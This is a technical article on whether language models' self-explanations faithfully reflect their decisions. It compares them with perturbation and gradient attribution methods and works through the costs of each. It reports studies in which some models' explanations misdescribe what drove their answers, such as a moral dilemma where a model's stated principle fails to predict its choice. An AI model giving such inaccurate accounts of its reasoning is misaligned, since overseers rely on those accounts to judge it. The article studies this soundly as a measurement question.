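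Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the same gap in models of up to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. When a model names phrases to explain its output, they describe those phrases as its "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. They also found that some of the models' counterfactuals didn't change the label. By contrast, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that models' counterfactuals typically did change it, though often with larger edits than necessary.

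Randl and colleagues' remedy is to generate several counterfactuals at a high temperature and keep one that passes the check. If each attempt has a 40% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five works (1 − 0.6⁵). In their experiments, this approach was 16 times faster than SHAP on average.

This approach works whether or not the model can explain its own behavior accurately, because the model only has to propose plausible edits. Rerunning it on the edited inputs shows which edits change the label. This makes the approach more like a perturbation method than a self-explanation, and therefore more trustworthy. When several edits change the label, the shortest one gives the most specific explanation.

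### Do explanations predict behaviour?

The largest test of simulatability is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026. It covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions. In most of the tasks, a model read a short profile and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. The second question in each pair changed at most two details of the profile. Five other models then predicted the model's second answer, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

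Explanations helped predict every model's answers, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no observer can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from run to run. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% reached using the explanations.

Some explanations failed seriously, which the average doesn't show. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

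In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

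Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. There is only weak evidence that this is because models hide socially sensitive reasons. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The researchers think the models mostly struggled to describe how they had used the details that mattered to the task.

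The study found no clear link between size and faithfulness among the closed models, although explanations improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family. Faithfulness may rise sharply with size until models reach a modest level of ability, then rise little after that. If so, the gain of 12 points per doubling among open-weight models would be a poor predictor of gains among the newest closed models.

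Much of the benefit also had little to do with self-knowledge, since another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of it. The models' own explanations had an NSG of between 30% and 36%, only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than that of explanations by other models.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used simulatability to compare self-explanations directly with attributions. Three open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For 1,204 pairs of questions, GPT-5 mini then tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. To put the attributions into words as well, Hong and Roth inserted the top result from MExGen, the perturbation method, into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

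The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution: top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution: reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
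| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Attributed sentences were more useful than explanations the models wrote after answering, but less useful than reasoning they wrote before answering. Single words did not help, though they may be more informative for a film review, where one word can decide the label, than for a question whose answer depends on a whole sentence.

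Some of these differences are hard to attribute to faithfulness. Adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama-3-8B, although it shouldn't make the explanation less informative. Rewording the attributed evidence as one fluent sentence removed most of the gain. The scores therefore depend partly on how GPT-5 mini responds to the wording.

The gain from reasoning also carries over between models. Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers, so only about a quarter of the gain was specific to Llama. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question. That would help an observer predict the answer of any model that uses the passage correctly.

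Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, use a stricter test and reach a less favourable conclusion. They call an explanation sufficient if the model gives the same output for other inputs that could have the same explanation. Suppose a model labels a film review positive and explains that the reviewer praises the film for being educational. The model then writes other reviews that fit this explanation and labels them the same way it labelled the first. If it labels many of them negative, the explanation has left out something that mattered to the original label.

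They prove that the result can depend on which other inputs the tester chooses. An explanation that cites the word "education" might be sufficient for a set of sincere reviews but not for a set that includes sarcastic ones. They therefore let the model write the alternatives, a choice that should favour its explanation. The explanations were still insufficient, and larger or more capable models did no better.

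This is consistent with the positive results, because an explanation can improve an observer's predictions without including everything that determined the output. But a bank that has to give a customer the full reasons for refusing a loan needs a complete explanation, which current self-explanations don't provide.

### Closed models and the missing comparison

Outsiders can't get gradients from closed models, so studies that directly compare self-explanations with gradients or LRP use open-weight models, most of them small and from 2023 or 2024. Studies of newer closed models test self-explanations alone or compare them with other models' explanations. The public doesn't know whether GPT-6 Astra's explanations of its labels are better than gradient-based ones would be.

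Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Self-explanations seem to improve with model size, at least at first, and some attribution methods ranked differently on a 70-billion-parameter model than on smaller ones. Researchers could partly check this by running the same comparison on a much larger open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, through a service like NDIF.

A company that uses a closed model can still test self-explanations on its own texts, and compare them with occlusion, because both need only the API. Suppose it takes 300 reviews and sends each one in a new conversation with the named words masked, with the same number of random words masked, and with everything masked. It also sends the unaltered review a second time, since some labels will change by chance. These results are made up:

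| What the company sends | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| The same review again | 6 (2%) |
| Random words masked | 69 (23%) |
| Named words masked | 90 (30%) |
| Every word masked | 210 (70%) |

Masking the named words changed more labels than masking random ones, but not by much. To check whether the difference is real, the company should compare the results review by review. If 54 labels changed under both kinds of masking, then 36 changed only when the named words were masked and 15 only when the random words were. A fair coin tossed 51 times would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time, so the model's choice of words does carry some information. But 210 of the 300 labels did not change when the named words were masked, and for those reviews this test provides no evidence that the explanation is right.

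## Working out what each method costs

The test on 300 reviews takes 1,200 requests, on top of the 300 that produced the explanations. With a model like Claude Fable 5.2, the test costs about three times as much as producing the explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest self-explanations as a low-cost substitute for LIME, which is fair if we count only the cost of producing them and not the higher cost of testing them.

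Gradient methods have a reputation for being expensive because they need a model running on expensive hardware. Once the model is running, though, one explanation can cost less than a hundredth of a cent. Which method is cheapest therefore depends partly on how many explanations someone needs.

### The price of one request

API providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. If a method needs *n* requests, each with *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, it costs

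cost = *n* · (*I* · *p*_in + *O* · *p*_out) / 1,000,000,

where *p*_in and *p*_out are the prices per million tokens.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. These prices date from the model's launch on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the previous version, Fable 5.1, costs $10 and $50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, so the figures below apply to Astra too if it uses the same number of tokens.

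If the film review prompt has 300 tokens, nearly all of them instructions, and the output has 210, of which 200 are hidden reasoning, one request costs (300 × 8 + 210 × 40)/1,000,000 = $0.0108. The output accounts for 78% of that cost, although the customer sees only about ten of the output tokens.

The table prices each method for the running example, counting the full stop as a ninth token that a method can delete.

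| Method | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | $0.011 |
| Label and self-explanation in one reply | 1 | $0.014 |
| Occlusion | 10 | $0.11 |
| LIME, ten requests per token | 90 | $0.97 |
| Exact Shapley values | 512 | $5.53 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | $54.00 |

LIME's default of 5,000 requests makes little sense for a review this short. Nine tokens allow only 512 different copies, so LIME would send most of them several times. Exact Shapley values need each copy only once, which takes about a tenth as many requests. Huang and colleagues cut LIME to ten requests per token, which gives the 90 in the table.

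The occlusion figure is too low because Fable 5.2 returns no logprobs, so the user has to repeat each request to estimate a probability. At 400 runs of each version, which was enough to detect the illustrative ten-point effect of "rare", occlusion takes 4,000 requests and costs $43.20. With an API that returned logprobs, the same computation would take only ten requests.

### What a self-explanation really costs

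A self-explanation of 80 tokens adds 80 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.0032 to the cost of a request the company was sending anyway, for a total of $0.014. This assumes that asking for an explanation doesn't make the model reason for longer.

Asking for the explanation in a follow-up message prevents the request from affecting the label, but it costs more. Suppose the follow-up sends 550 input tokens, including the original conversation, its hidden reasoning and the new question, and the model writes another 200 tokens of reasoning before its 80-token explanation. The follow-up costs $0.0156, which brings the total for the label and explanation to about $0.026.

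Retries add a little to the cost. If a share *f* of replies fail the format check and the developer allows up to two retries, the average number of attempts is 1 + *f* + *f*². Qwen3.5-27B had a 17.6% failure rate in one of the format tests. At that rate, the average is 1.21 attempts, which raises the cost of the single-reply version from $0.014 to $0.017.

Testing costs much more than any of this:

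| What the company pays for | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 labels with self-explanations | 300 | $4.20 |
| The same 300 reviews sent again | 300 | $3.24 |
| Random words masked | 300 | $3.24 |
| Named words masked | 300 | $3.24 |
| Every word masked | 300 | $3.24 |

The four test runs cost $12.96 in total. If a company then explains 100,000 reviews with the same model and prompt, the test adds about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each. The company will have to pay for the test again whenever the provider changes the model.

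The test also measures only how reliable the explanations are on average. To check one explanation, perhaps because a customer has complained, someone could run the original and the masked review 40 times each. Those 80 requests cost $0.86, about 60 times as much as the explanation, and would detect only a large effect.

### What a gradient costs

The forward pass is the natural unit for measuring compute on a user's own hardware. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *P* parameters needs roughly 2 · *P* · *I* operations to process an input of *I* tokens. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 4.8 trillion operations for a 300-token prompt.

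As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. In the forward pass, a linear layer computes *y* = *Wx*, which takes one multiplication by the matrix *W*. The backward pass needs two calculations of that size, one that uses *W* and the incoming gradient to get the gradient for *x*, and another to get the gradient for *W*.

Only training needs the gradient for *W*. Attribution doesn't change the parameters, so software can compute just the input gradients and skip that half of the backward pass. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and there is no need to store a gradient for every parameter. The figures below still count the backward pass as twice the forward pass, so they are upper estimates.

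Gradient saliency and input times gradient each need one forward and one backward pass, which together take as much compute as three forward passes. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes about the same, since it only changes the rules of the backward pass. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, so 50 steps take as much compute as 150 forward passes, and 300 steps as much as 900.

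Integrated gradients can therefore take more compute than occlusion, even for someone who has the weights. For the film review, occlusion takes ten forward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 150. Integrated gradients takes less compute only when the input has about 150 or more pieces to score. Saliency takes less compute than occlusion for almost any input.

The number of passes grows with the length of the answer if each output token gets its own scores. Scoring 100 output tokens separately takes 100 backward passes, so saliency rises from the equivalent of three forward passes to about 201. Integrated gradients with 50 steps rises from 150 to about 10,050. Scoring the answer's total log probability instead takes only one backward pass (or one per step for integrated gradients), but gives each input word a single score for the whole answer.

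### Memory

The graphics processor (GPU) must hold the weights, which take 16 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per parameter. For a backward pass, it must also keep every layer's activations, because the gradient calculation uses them. If it runs only a forward pass, it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

As a rough estimate, each of this model's 32 layers stores about 80,000 two-byte numbers per token, so the 300-token prompt takes 1.5 gigabytes across all layers. That fits easily beside the weights on a 24-gigabyte card. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that a single consumer GPU can run any of the open-source models of up to 8 billion parameters that they tested.

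At the same rate, a 10,000-token prompt needs about 51 gigabytes for activations, three times as much as the weights. The user can reduce this by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass of computation. Integrated gradients needs no more memory than saliency if its steps run one after another. Running ten steps at once is faster but needs ten times the activation memory.

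### Renting a GPU

Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and performs 100 trillion useful operations per second. Both figures are illustrative, and a real estimate would use a quoted price and a measured speed. At that speed, one forward pass on the film review's prompt takes 0.048 seconds.

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Forward passes or equivalent | Time | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3 | 0.14 seconds | $0.00008 |
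| Occlusion | 10 | 0.5 seconds | $0.0003 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 7 seconds | $0.004 |
| Exact Shapley values | 512 | 25 seconds | $0.014 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | 4 minutes | $0.13 |

Even LIME's default costs 13 cents on the GPU, compared with $54 through the API. The GPU is cheaper because it runs a much smaller model, which writes no hidden reasoning and returns an exact probability from a single run. The 1,200 runs of the faithfulness test would take about a minute and cost three cents.

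These figures hold only while the GPU is busy. It costs $48 a day whether it explains one review or ten thousand, so the break-even volume is

explanations per day = daily cost of the GPU / API cost per explanation.

| API method replaced | Cost each | Break-even volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Label and self-explanation | $0.014 | 3,429 |
| Occlusion, one run per version | $0.108 | 444 |
| Exact Shapley values | $5.53 | 9 |
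| LIME, default setting | $54.00 | 1 |

A company that can save up its reviews and process them together doesn't need to rent the GPU all day. In one hour, it could run integrated gradients on about 500 reviews for $2, which lowers the break-even point against occlusion to 19 reviews. Loading the model and setting up the software also take time, and an engineer's first day on the project will probably cost more than a month of GPU rental.

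The attributions computed on the GPU explain Llama's labels, and Fable 5.2 may label the same review for different reasons. The break-even volume therefore applies to a company willing to have Llama do the labelling too. Using Llama's attributions to explain Fable's labels would make Llama a proxy model, which needs its own checks.

Open-weight models are also available through hosted APIs. Liu and colleagues list a hosted Llama 3.1 8B at $0.18 per million input or output tokens. At that price, a request with 300 input tokens and ten output tokens costs about $0.00006, and 5,000 of them cost 28 cents. Renting a GPU at $2 an hour would be cheaper only above roughly 860,000 requests a day. For smaller volumes, the main reason to rent one is to get gradients, or logprobs if the host doesn't return them.

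Larger models raise the fixed cost. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so they need at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs, before counting activations. At $2 an hour each, the GPUs cost $528 a day, which raises the break-even against single-run occlusion on Fable 5.2 to almost 4,900 reviews.

### What researchers have measured

Huang and colleagues' shortened version of LIME took about 20 minutes and an average of 183 requests per explanation, or 6.6 seconds per request. All the experiments on one review, including the faithfulness tests, took about half an hour. Because of the time and cost, the researchers used only 100 reviews.

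Each request also produced more output than LIME alone needs, because ChatGPT wrote word scores as well as a label for every altered copy. At Fable 5.2's prices, 80 extra output tokens per request would raise the cost of 183 requests from $1.98 to $2.56.

Liu and colleagues used 1,000 requests per explanation and estimate that explaining 50 examples this way on GPT-4o costs over $100, or about $2 per explanation. The same 1,000 requests would cost $10.80 at the running example's rate, because Fable 5.2 costs more per token and generates hidden reasoning. In their example, a user wants to shorten a prompt by finding the parts that contribute least. The explanations can easily cost more than the shorter prompt would save.

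*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) reports the largest number of requests. It used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt, such as "academic" or "plain", affected models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The main experiment tested 200 combinations of adjectives for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 requests per model. Follow-up studies of word position and word pairs brought the total for five models to about 1,425,000. At $0.0108 a request, the main experiment would cost $616 per model and the whole project about $15,400.

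Even so, 200 combinations are few for 100 adjectives. Malmqvist says they were enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but the estimates for those in the middle were noisier. He describes the cost as a one-time expense, since a model's profile can guide prompts for other applications, but his own results cast doubt on that. When he repeated the analysis on a different set of questions, the new ranking of adjectives barely correlated with the old one for either of the two models he compared.

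According to Mindful Modeler, computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred requests, which would cost $2.16 on Fable 5.2. The number of requests depends on the length of the text, what replaces the missing words and how much the model's output varies.

### Longer inputs

A longer input makes each request more expensive, and for most query methods it also increases the number of requests. If a 600-word article brings the prompt to 1,100 tokens, one request costs $0.0172. Deleting each word in turn takes 601 requests, for a total of $10.34. An article twice as long costs $28.34, which is 2.7 times as much. Deleting sentences instead of words costs 53 cents for the shorter article, which has 30 sentences.

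A self-explanation that names a few words of the 600-word article still takes one request and costs about two cents. If the model scores every word instead, at nine output tokens per word, the list alone takes 5,400 tokens and costs 22 cents. The model also has more chances to skip a word.

A cost estimate based on an older model's token counts can also be too low. Anthropic says Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models.

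### Hidden reasoning

Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that customers pay for all the reasoning a model generates, even if they receive only a summary or none of it. In the page's sample usage report, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning. Real replies also include this count, so a user can send 20 typical reviews and calculate the average before sending thousands of requests.

This number affects the total more than almost anything else does:

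| Reasoning tokens per request | One request | Occlusion | LIME, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.0028 | $0.03 | $14 |
| 200 | $0.0108 | $0.11 | $54 |
| 1,000 | $0.0428 | $0.43 | $214 |

At the low effort setting, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, which may include labelling a short review. Customers can turn reasoning off entirely on the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, but not on Fable 5.2. The saving from using low effort is legitimate only if the product also runs at that setting.

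### Caching

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its work on text it has recently processed. On Fable 5.2, reading a token from the cache costs a fortieth of the normal input price. Caching is of limited use for explanations because, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the reused text must run unbroken from the start of the prompt and be at least 512 tokens long. The film review's 300-token prompt is too short, so the API processes it at full price without returning an error.

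A longer prompt qualifies for caching, but only the text before the first altered word can be reused. LIME's random deletions often come early. If a method deletes each sentence with a probability of one half, half of the copies differ from the original at the first sentence and three quarters by the second. Putting the instructions and any examples before the document lets every copy share them. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, so even free input would take only 22% off the running example's bill.

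Caching is far more useful for repeated runs of the same text, which are necessary when an API doesn't return logprobs. Sending a 10,000-token document 400 times costs $32 for the input at the normal price. With caching, the first request costs $0.10, because writing to the cache carries a 25% surcharge, and the other 399 cost $0.80 in total. The user has to wait for the first response to begin before sending the rest, and each request has to start within five minutes of the last.

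### Batches and rate limits

Perturbation methods suit batch processing, in which the provider returns results later at a discount. Anthropic charges half price for input and output, which brings exact Shapley values for the film review down to $2.76 and default LIME to $27. The discount combines with caching. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can hold up to 100,000 requests, and most batches finish within an hour, though some may take up to 24 hours or expire. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

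A batch works only if the user knows all its requests in advance. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite choose their deletions at the start, so each needs only one batch. The bandit method chooses each deletion after seeing the previous result, so 60 queries would need 60 batches, one after another. MExGen needs two, one for the sentences and another for the phrases inside the important ones.

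When the user wants immediate results, the provider's rate limits determine how fast a method can run. The lowest set of standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows Fable 5.2 customers 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute. At 210 output tokens a request, a user would reach the output limit first, at 476 requests a minute. The 183 requests that took Huang and colleagues 20 minutes would take less than half a minute if the user sent them in parallel, and default LIME would take ten and a half minutes. A sudden burst of requests can still trigger an error below these limits, because Anthropic also restricts how fast a customer's usage can grow. Batches are exempt from that restriction.

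Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 for customers on its Start tier. That pays for about 46,000 requests like the running example's, enough for nine default LIME explanations or 90 sets of exact Shapley values. The same $500 would pay for 35,000 labels with self-explanations.

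## Reducing the cost with a proxy model or a combined method

Several methods cost far less than a full perturbation search on a closed model because each replaces some of the queries with an assumption. The user has to check that the assumption holds.

| Approach | What the user needs | What it avoids paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a cheaper model instead | A proxy model, and enough queries to the closed model to check it | Most of the altered copies sent to the closed model |
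| Search only among the words the model names | The same access as the perturbation method it uses | Testing words that probably don't matter |
| Train a small substitute on the model's answers | Text only, but thousands of answers | All queries to the model after training |
| Ask a model which sources support an answer | The question, the answer and the sources | Running the model again with sources removed |
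| Train the model to explain itself | Fine-tuning access and label probabilities | A perturbation search for each new explanation |

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

LIME with 1,000 requests costs $10.80 per review on Claude Fable 5.2, but about six cents on a hosted Llama 3.1 8B. A company could send the altered reviews to Llama and use the scores to explain Fable's labels. This works only if deleting a word affects both models similarly. Liu and colleagues developed a two-part check for this, called screen-and-apply.

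The first part tests whether the proxy is good enough for the task as a whole. LIME's linear formula can predict the label of any altered copy of a review, and Liu and colleagues define fidelity as the share of copies for which this prediction matches the expensive model's label. For each test review *x*ᵢ, they compare a formula fitted to the proxy with one fitted directly to the expensive model:

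*d*ᵢ = *q*_proxy(*x*ᵢ) − 0.9 · *q*_direct(*x*ᵢ),

where *q* is the fidelity. A positive value means that the proxy explanation reaches at least 90% of the direct one's fidelity. After each new review, the software computes a 95% confidence interval for the average difference,

*d̄* ± *t* · *s*/√*n*,

where *d̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the *n* differences so far, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. The proxy passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if it is all below. It also fails if 50 reviews don't settle the matter.

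Suppose the differences for ten reviews average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The interval runs from −0.007 to 0.107, so the test continues. If the average and standard deviation are the same after 20 reviews, the interval runs from 0.013 to 0.087 and the proxy passes. Checking after every review gives a weak proxy extra chances to pass by luck. But the test's precision in Liu and colleagues' experiments was 98.9%, so nearly all the proxies that passed met the target.

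In the second part of the check, the company compares Llama's and Fable's labels for every review. If the labels match, the company uses Llama's explanation. If they differ, it pays for a direct explanation of Fable.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 models. The table shows the fidelity of LIME explanations of GPT-4o.

| Task | Fitted to GPT-4o | Fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% |
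| Full film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Short answers to open questions | 97.7% | 89.4% |

In every row, the proxy explanation has more than 90% of the direct explanation's fidelity, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by "over 90% fidelity". They report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, up from 88.2% in an earlier version of their paper. The 90.5% figure matches the average for the best proxies when they run on the user's own hardware and count as free. With proxies that run through a paid API, the average is about 87%. For GPT-4o mini, which is cheaper to query, it is about 75%.

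The company would still spend most of its money on the closed model. Suppose it explains 1,000 reviews and the two models disagree on 7% of them:

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Direct explanations of 50 test reviews | $540 |
| Direct explanations of 70 reviews with different labels | $756 |
| Everything run on Llama | $55 |
| **Total** | **$1,351** |
| Direct explanations of all 1,000 reviews | $10,800 |

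These figures assume one run per altered copy. That was enough for Liu and colleagues because GPT-4o returned logprobs, which Fable doesn't.

### The same label for different reasons

Matching labels are weak evidence that two models relied on the same words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families by removing parts of the input one at a time and measuring how much each model's output changed. The models agreed on answers much more than on which parts of the input mattered. Fable and Llama might both label the running example "positive", with Fable relying mostly on "rare" and Llama on "entertainment".

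Checking that the labels match helps. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B had 58.6% fidelity to GPT-4o. This rose to 73.4% when Liu and colleagues kept only the questions that both models answered the same way. Direct explanations reached 80.4%.

But a formula can have a high fidelity score and still rank the words wrongly. If 90% of the altered copies of a review are still labelled "positive", a formula that always predicts "positive" has a fidelity of 90%, whatever scores it gives the words. This problem is especially likely with film reviews that contain several favourable words.

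The models in Liu and colleagues' study are also old, and the study doesn't cover the newest closed models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. The researchers acknowledge that small proxies may match large models less well on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. A proxy is probably safer for explaining how a model sorts short film reviews than how it reaches a difficult legal judgement.

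A proxy can still be useful when the user doesn't need the exact reason for each output. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt, then removed the ones with negative attributions. Accuracy on film reviews recovered to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

An open model can also process the closed model's actual answer. *Sightline* (2026), a system for tracing which inputs influence an output, feeds the recorded prompt and output into an open model and reads that model's attention weights. This takes one forward pass and needs only the text of the exchange. However, Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns were very similar across models but only weakly predicted how removing an input would change the output. Two open models could therefore give the same attention scores and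 both misidentify which inputs influenced the closed model's answer.

To catch a misleading proxy, the company can mask the words the proxy ranks highest in a few hundred reviews and check whether the closed model's label changes more often than when random words are masked. It should repeat this test whenever either model changes.

### Using a self-explanation to narrow the search

A perturbation method can use a self-explanation to choose which words to delete, so that it doesn't have to test them all. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called Ellmer on this idea. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether one shop's "Nikon D850" and another's "Nikon D750" are the same camera.

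For explanations at the level of single words, Ellmer works as follows:

1. It asks the model for an answer and word scores with three different prompts. One is plain, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one includes ten worked examples.
2. It takes the five highest-scored words from each reply and keeps the five that appear most often.
3. If the scores of those words add up to less than 0.5, it adds more words.
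4. It runs an ordinary perturbation method on the selected words only.

Suppose someone applies this to a 600-word article on Fable 5.2. Deleting each word in turn costs $10.34. With five selected words, only 32 copies are possible, so the user can calculate exact Shapley values for those words. This takes 35 requests, including the three self-explanations, and costs about 61 cents, again with one run per copy.

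Teofili and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets and found that the models' self-explanations changed considerably with the prompt. They compared the rankings from each pair of prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for GPT-5 but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude.

The researchers measured faithfulness by removing a growing share of the top-ranked words and calculating the area under the resulting curve of the model's performance. A lower score means a more faithful explanation. Claude's self-explanations scored 0.13 at best, while a full search with CERTA scored 0.03. Ellmer, which used CERTA on the selected words, scored 0.05. Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt included worked examples. Ellmer's faithfulness hardly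 depended on whether the answer was right.

The exact scores may not be reliable. For example, the word-level results of GPT-5's searches are identical to Claude's results for whole fields on all ten datasets, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The overall result doesn't depend on that set, since the searches beat self-explanations for all three models.

Teofili and colleagues report in their abstract that Ellmer reduces cost by up to a factor of ten, but in their results section they report that it uses ten to a hundred times fewer tokens than a full search. The smaller saving is the safer one to plan for, particularly with short inputs. With a review as short as the running example, there is little left to save.

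Ellmer can't find a decisive word that all three self-explanations leave out. If the model relies on "Offers" but its explanations list only "rare", "entertainment" and "education", the search never deletes "Offers". The 0.5 threshold doesn't help, because it uses scores the model wrote itself. The user can check for this problem with one extra request that deletes all the selected words at once. If the model still gives the same confident answer, something outside the selection is enough to produce it.

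### Training a substitute on the model's answers

A company that explains outputs for the same task every day could train a small network to produce the explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* introduces such a method, ESCI, which needs only the text of the closed model's answers.

ESCI first trains a network to give each pair of prompt and answer a number called an energy, which should be low when the two belong together. During training, the network sees real pairs alongside mismatched ones, such as part of a prompt with part of another prompt's answer. For a real pair (*x*, *y*), the loss is

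*L* = −log[*h*(*x*, *y*) / (*h*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *h*(*x*′, *y*′))], with *h* = exp(−*E*/τ),

where *E* is the energy, τ is a constant and the sum covers the mismatched pairs. If τ is 1, the real pair has an energy of 1 and the only mismatched pair has an energy of 3, the loss is 0.127. Raising the mismatched pair's energy lowers it further.

A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the answer. Training favors selections where the selected sentences have low energy when paired with that part of the answer and the remaining sentences have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short.

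In the experiments, training ESCI took 20,000 queries to the target model, and each explanation after that needs none. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total beyond 20 prompts. That comparison favours ESCI, because the prompts averaged only about 15 sentences. Deleting each sentence once takes about 16 queries per prompt, and compared with that method, ESCI uses fewer queries only beyond about 1,250 prompts.

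The researchers tested faithfulness by asking two models to write short biographies from lists of facts. The faithfulness score, where higher is better, is how well the model reproduces a chosen sentence of the biography when it sees only the selected facts, minus how well it does so without them.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
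| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random facts | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI comes close to LIME without querying the model for each explanation. On this measure, which the researchers treat as their gold standard, ESCI beats only Llama's self-explanations, although the paper says it beats both models'. It did beat both on two other measures. The researchers also trained ESCI on GPT-4o mini, but there they checked only whether its choices agreed with those of other language models.

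ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, and the researchers describe it as observational rather than causal. It may select a sentence because it is on the same topic as the answer, even if that sentence had no effect on the answer. ESCI is also specific to the task it was trained on and can't rank the words of a one-sentence film review.

If the provider changes the model, ESCI keeps producing explanations based on the old one, with no error or change in cost to reveal the problem. A company can catch this by regularly deleting the selected sentences from some recent prompts and running the current model on what remains.

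### Judging which sources support an answer

When a search engine writes an answer from several web pages, its operator may want to divide the credit among those pages. Computing exact Shapley values for six pages requires generating and judging 64 versions of the answer, one for each possible set of pages. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) replaces these repeated runs with judgements about the one answer the user received.

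A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. The value of any set of pages *I* is then

*U*(*I*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max over *i* in *I* of *v*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢⱼ is the support that page *i* gives to point *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the point's weight. Only the best page in the set counts for each point, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate.

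Suppose three pages support a point with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. All three score at least 0.2, so they share that part equally and get 0.067 each. The two better pages share the next 0.4 equally, and the best page gets the last 0.3. The final credits are 0.067, 0.267 and 0.567, which add up to 0.9.

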